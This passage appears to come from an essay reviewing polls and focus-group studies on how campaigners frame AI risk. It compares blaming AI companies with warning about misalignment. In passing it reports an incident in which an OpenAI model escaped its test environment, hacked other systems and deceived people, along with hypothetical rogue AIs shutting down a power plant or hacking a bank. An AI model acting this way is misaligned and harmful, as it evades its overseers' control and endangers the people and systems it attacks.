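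Stone's survey included a randomised test of naming different rivals. Mentioning dependence on American technology raised support for British control of AI by ten points, compared with two for mentioning competition with China. People who had voted for Reform responded more to China. Naming a culprit may therefore gain a campaign support from one group and lose it support from another.

American researchers have run other randomised tests. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (Lyman Stone, not the Daniel Stone of the British study) (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, which has publicly opposed federal pre-emption of state AI laws. They showed each respondent a candidate with a randomly assigned party and position on AI, then asked whether the position would affect their vote. Trump and Harris voters both favoured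 candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. The test measured what respondents said they would do, and it compared different policies rather than different descriptions of one policy.

In the same survey, about 70% of respondents supported major fines for companies if an AI gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% did if an AI went rogue and shut down a power plant. Since support was nearly the same whether a person misused the system or it acted by itself, campaigners may not have to avoid mentioning misalignment to win support for liability.

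Blue Rose Research combined experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. Its example script promises to guarantee jobs and healthcare at the expense of corporations and billionaires. The published comparison doesn't list videos about losing control of AI separately.

No randomised test published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare messages that blame companies with messages about loss of control for the same policy. Such a test would be fairly easy to run with the three leaflets above and a control group that reads only the text of the bill. With about 1,000 people per group, it could detect a five-point difference in support for a law that some 80% already favour.

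### When a real incident replaces a warning

The British fieldwork predates the break-ins of summer 2026, so some of its results may already be out of date. In Stone's focus groups that April, one woman called the loss-of-control message "scaremongering", and another said people could just pull the plug.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held before and after details of an AI incident emerged. In late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing but conservatives did not, as one might expect with such distrusted messengers. The August script described the incident, which involved the AI firm Hugging Face and in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of it.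 Many were horrified, and dangers that had seemed like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction. Focus groups are also too small to measure an effect precisely. But the result seriously challenges the idea that misalignment is too abstract for the public, since an actual escape is more concrete than a forecast.

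The July participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign might therefore be able to win people's support without making them more afraid.

| Study | What it compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 messages on six themes | Stated action |
| Navigator Research | Messages about different harms | Concern |
| Kestin and Soares | Views before and after a talk | Concern and priority |
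| Wilson | Self-reported change after an article | Concern and support |
| Stone | Five policy messages | Persuasiveness, closest to support |
| Toscano and Stone | Candidates' positions | Stated vote |
| Blue Rose Research | Political videos | Stated support for a party |
| Engagious | Scripts with and without a real incident | Concern and support |

### Whether to lead with controllers or misalignment

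A message about the people who control AI draws on fears and distrust that many people already have. It also identifies somebody who can act. A chief executive can obey a law or appear before a committee, and voters can put pressure on a minister who fails to enforce the law.

Stone argues that blaming AI itself encourages resignation. In the focus groups, people who talked about machines outrunning humans tended to think it was too late to act, while those who talked about the rich and powerful were more likely to demand action. Stone therefore advises campaigners never to present AI as the actor. But the study had 48 participants and no experiment, and the link could easily run the other way, since people who have already given up may be drawn to stories about unstoppable machines. In the experiment on human-like language, such wording had little apparent effect on how much responsibility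 people assigned to developers.

One argument for telling the public about misalignment directly is that people's beliefs about who causes harm can limit the solutions they consider. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) shows this through 25 two-hour interviews with Americans, conducted for the FrameWorks Institute with the MacArthur Foundation. Participants saw technology as an objective tool made with good intentions, so they attributed harm to "bad actors" and thought regulation was for stopping them. The other remedies they saw were training for users and self-regulation by technology companies. People who think this way have little reason to ask for tests of the system itself.

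Conklin and colleagues were concerned about biased algorithms in policing, child welfare and healthcare, but the problem is much the same for misalignment. They advised explaining how regulation would affect a system's design and data as well as its users. Campaigners can do this and still blame the people responsible.

The interviews are also evidence that the public's choice of villain changes. In 2021 participants generally trusted the technology industry's intentions, but five years later most Americans distrusted the people running AI companies. The comparison is rough, because 25 interviews can't represent a country, but the target of public anger could well change again. If a campaign relies entirely on blaming greedy billionaires, a company could weaken it by appointing a likeable chief executive or sharing its profits, even if its next model were no safer. People also disagree about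 individual villains. In Stone's survey, 44% of Reform voters viewed Musk favourably, compared with 3% of Green voters.

Support for AI rules may hold even when the way they are described changes. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most American voters still preferred stricter rules when warned that China might take the lead.

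Messages about misalignment have political risks of their own, because a politician can accept a warning that names no one responsible and then ask the industry only for promises. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and seconds later praised American companies' voluntary rules. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* argues, however, that such warnings strengthen the case for regulation by showing how wide the risks are, and Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that they distract readers from present harms.

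One sentence can combine the two approaches: "Companies are building AI systems that they can't reliably control, and the law should stop them from using or releasing a system that fails an independent test." This names people who can act and describes the actual danger, and it holds even if those people aren't greedy. Support for fining a company whose AI goes rogue suggests that many people would accept this message, although a randomised test could show otherwise.

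### When a frame becomes misleading

A false or unsupported claim can make a frame dishonest, but selection alone can't, because every leaflet leaves something out. Blue Rose Research's sample script says "AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, and the firm's presentation gives no source for the projection. A viewer who votes because of that number may have been misled, even if the job guarantee is sensible.

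A frame can also mislead people about what a policy does even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a campaign promotes a testing bill with stories of chatbots harming teenagers, but the tests cover only weapons and cyberattacks. Parents would wrongly think the law protected their children from the chatbots. The same stories would be fair if the tests also covered chatbots' behavior toward children.

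Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy risks misleading supporters. They want anger about present harms to produce audits, liability and testing that also guard against catastrophe. They warn that campaigns could stall at shallow measures such as age limits, so they say campaigners should deliberately link everyday harms to these wider rules. Allies can support a law for different reasons, as long as they don't lie about them. If the campaign makes the link in public, people can decide whether they agree with it. But if it recruits parents to protect children while privately regarding the issue as a way to stop superintelligence, the parents could reasonably feel used.

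Stone's rule against presenting AI as the actor can cause a similar problem. If an agent chooses a target that no employee picked, it is false to say "the company hacked a bank." Saying "the company ran an agent that it failed to contain" is accurate and still gives voters someone to hold responsible.

Campaigners who talk about misalignment can mislead too. Kestin and Soares asked their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". A poster saying that people at Harvard put the chance of catastrophe at 70% would leave out that assumption and that the audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction.
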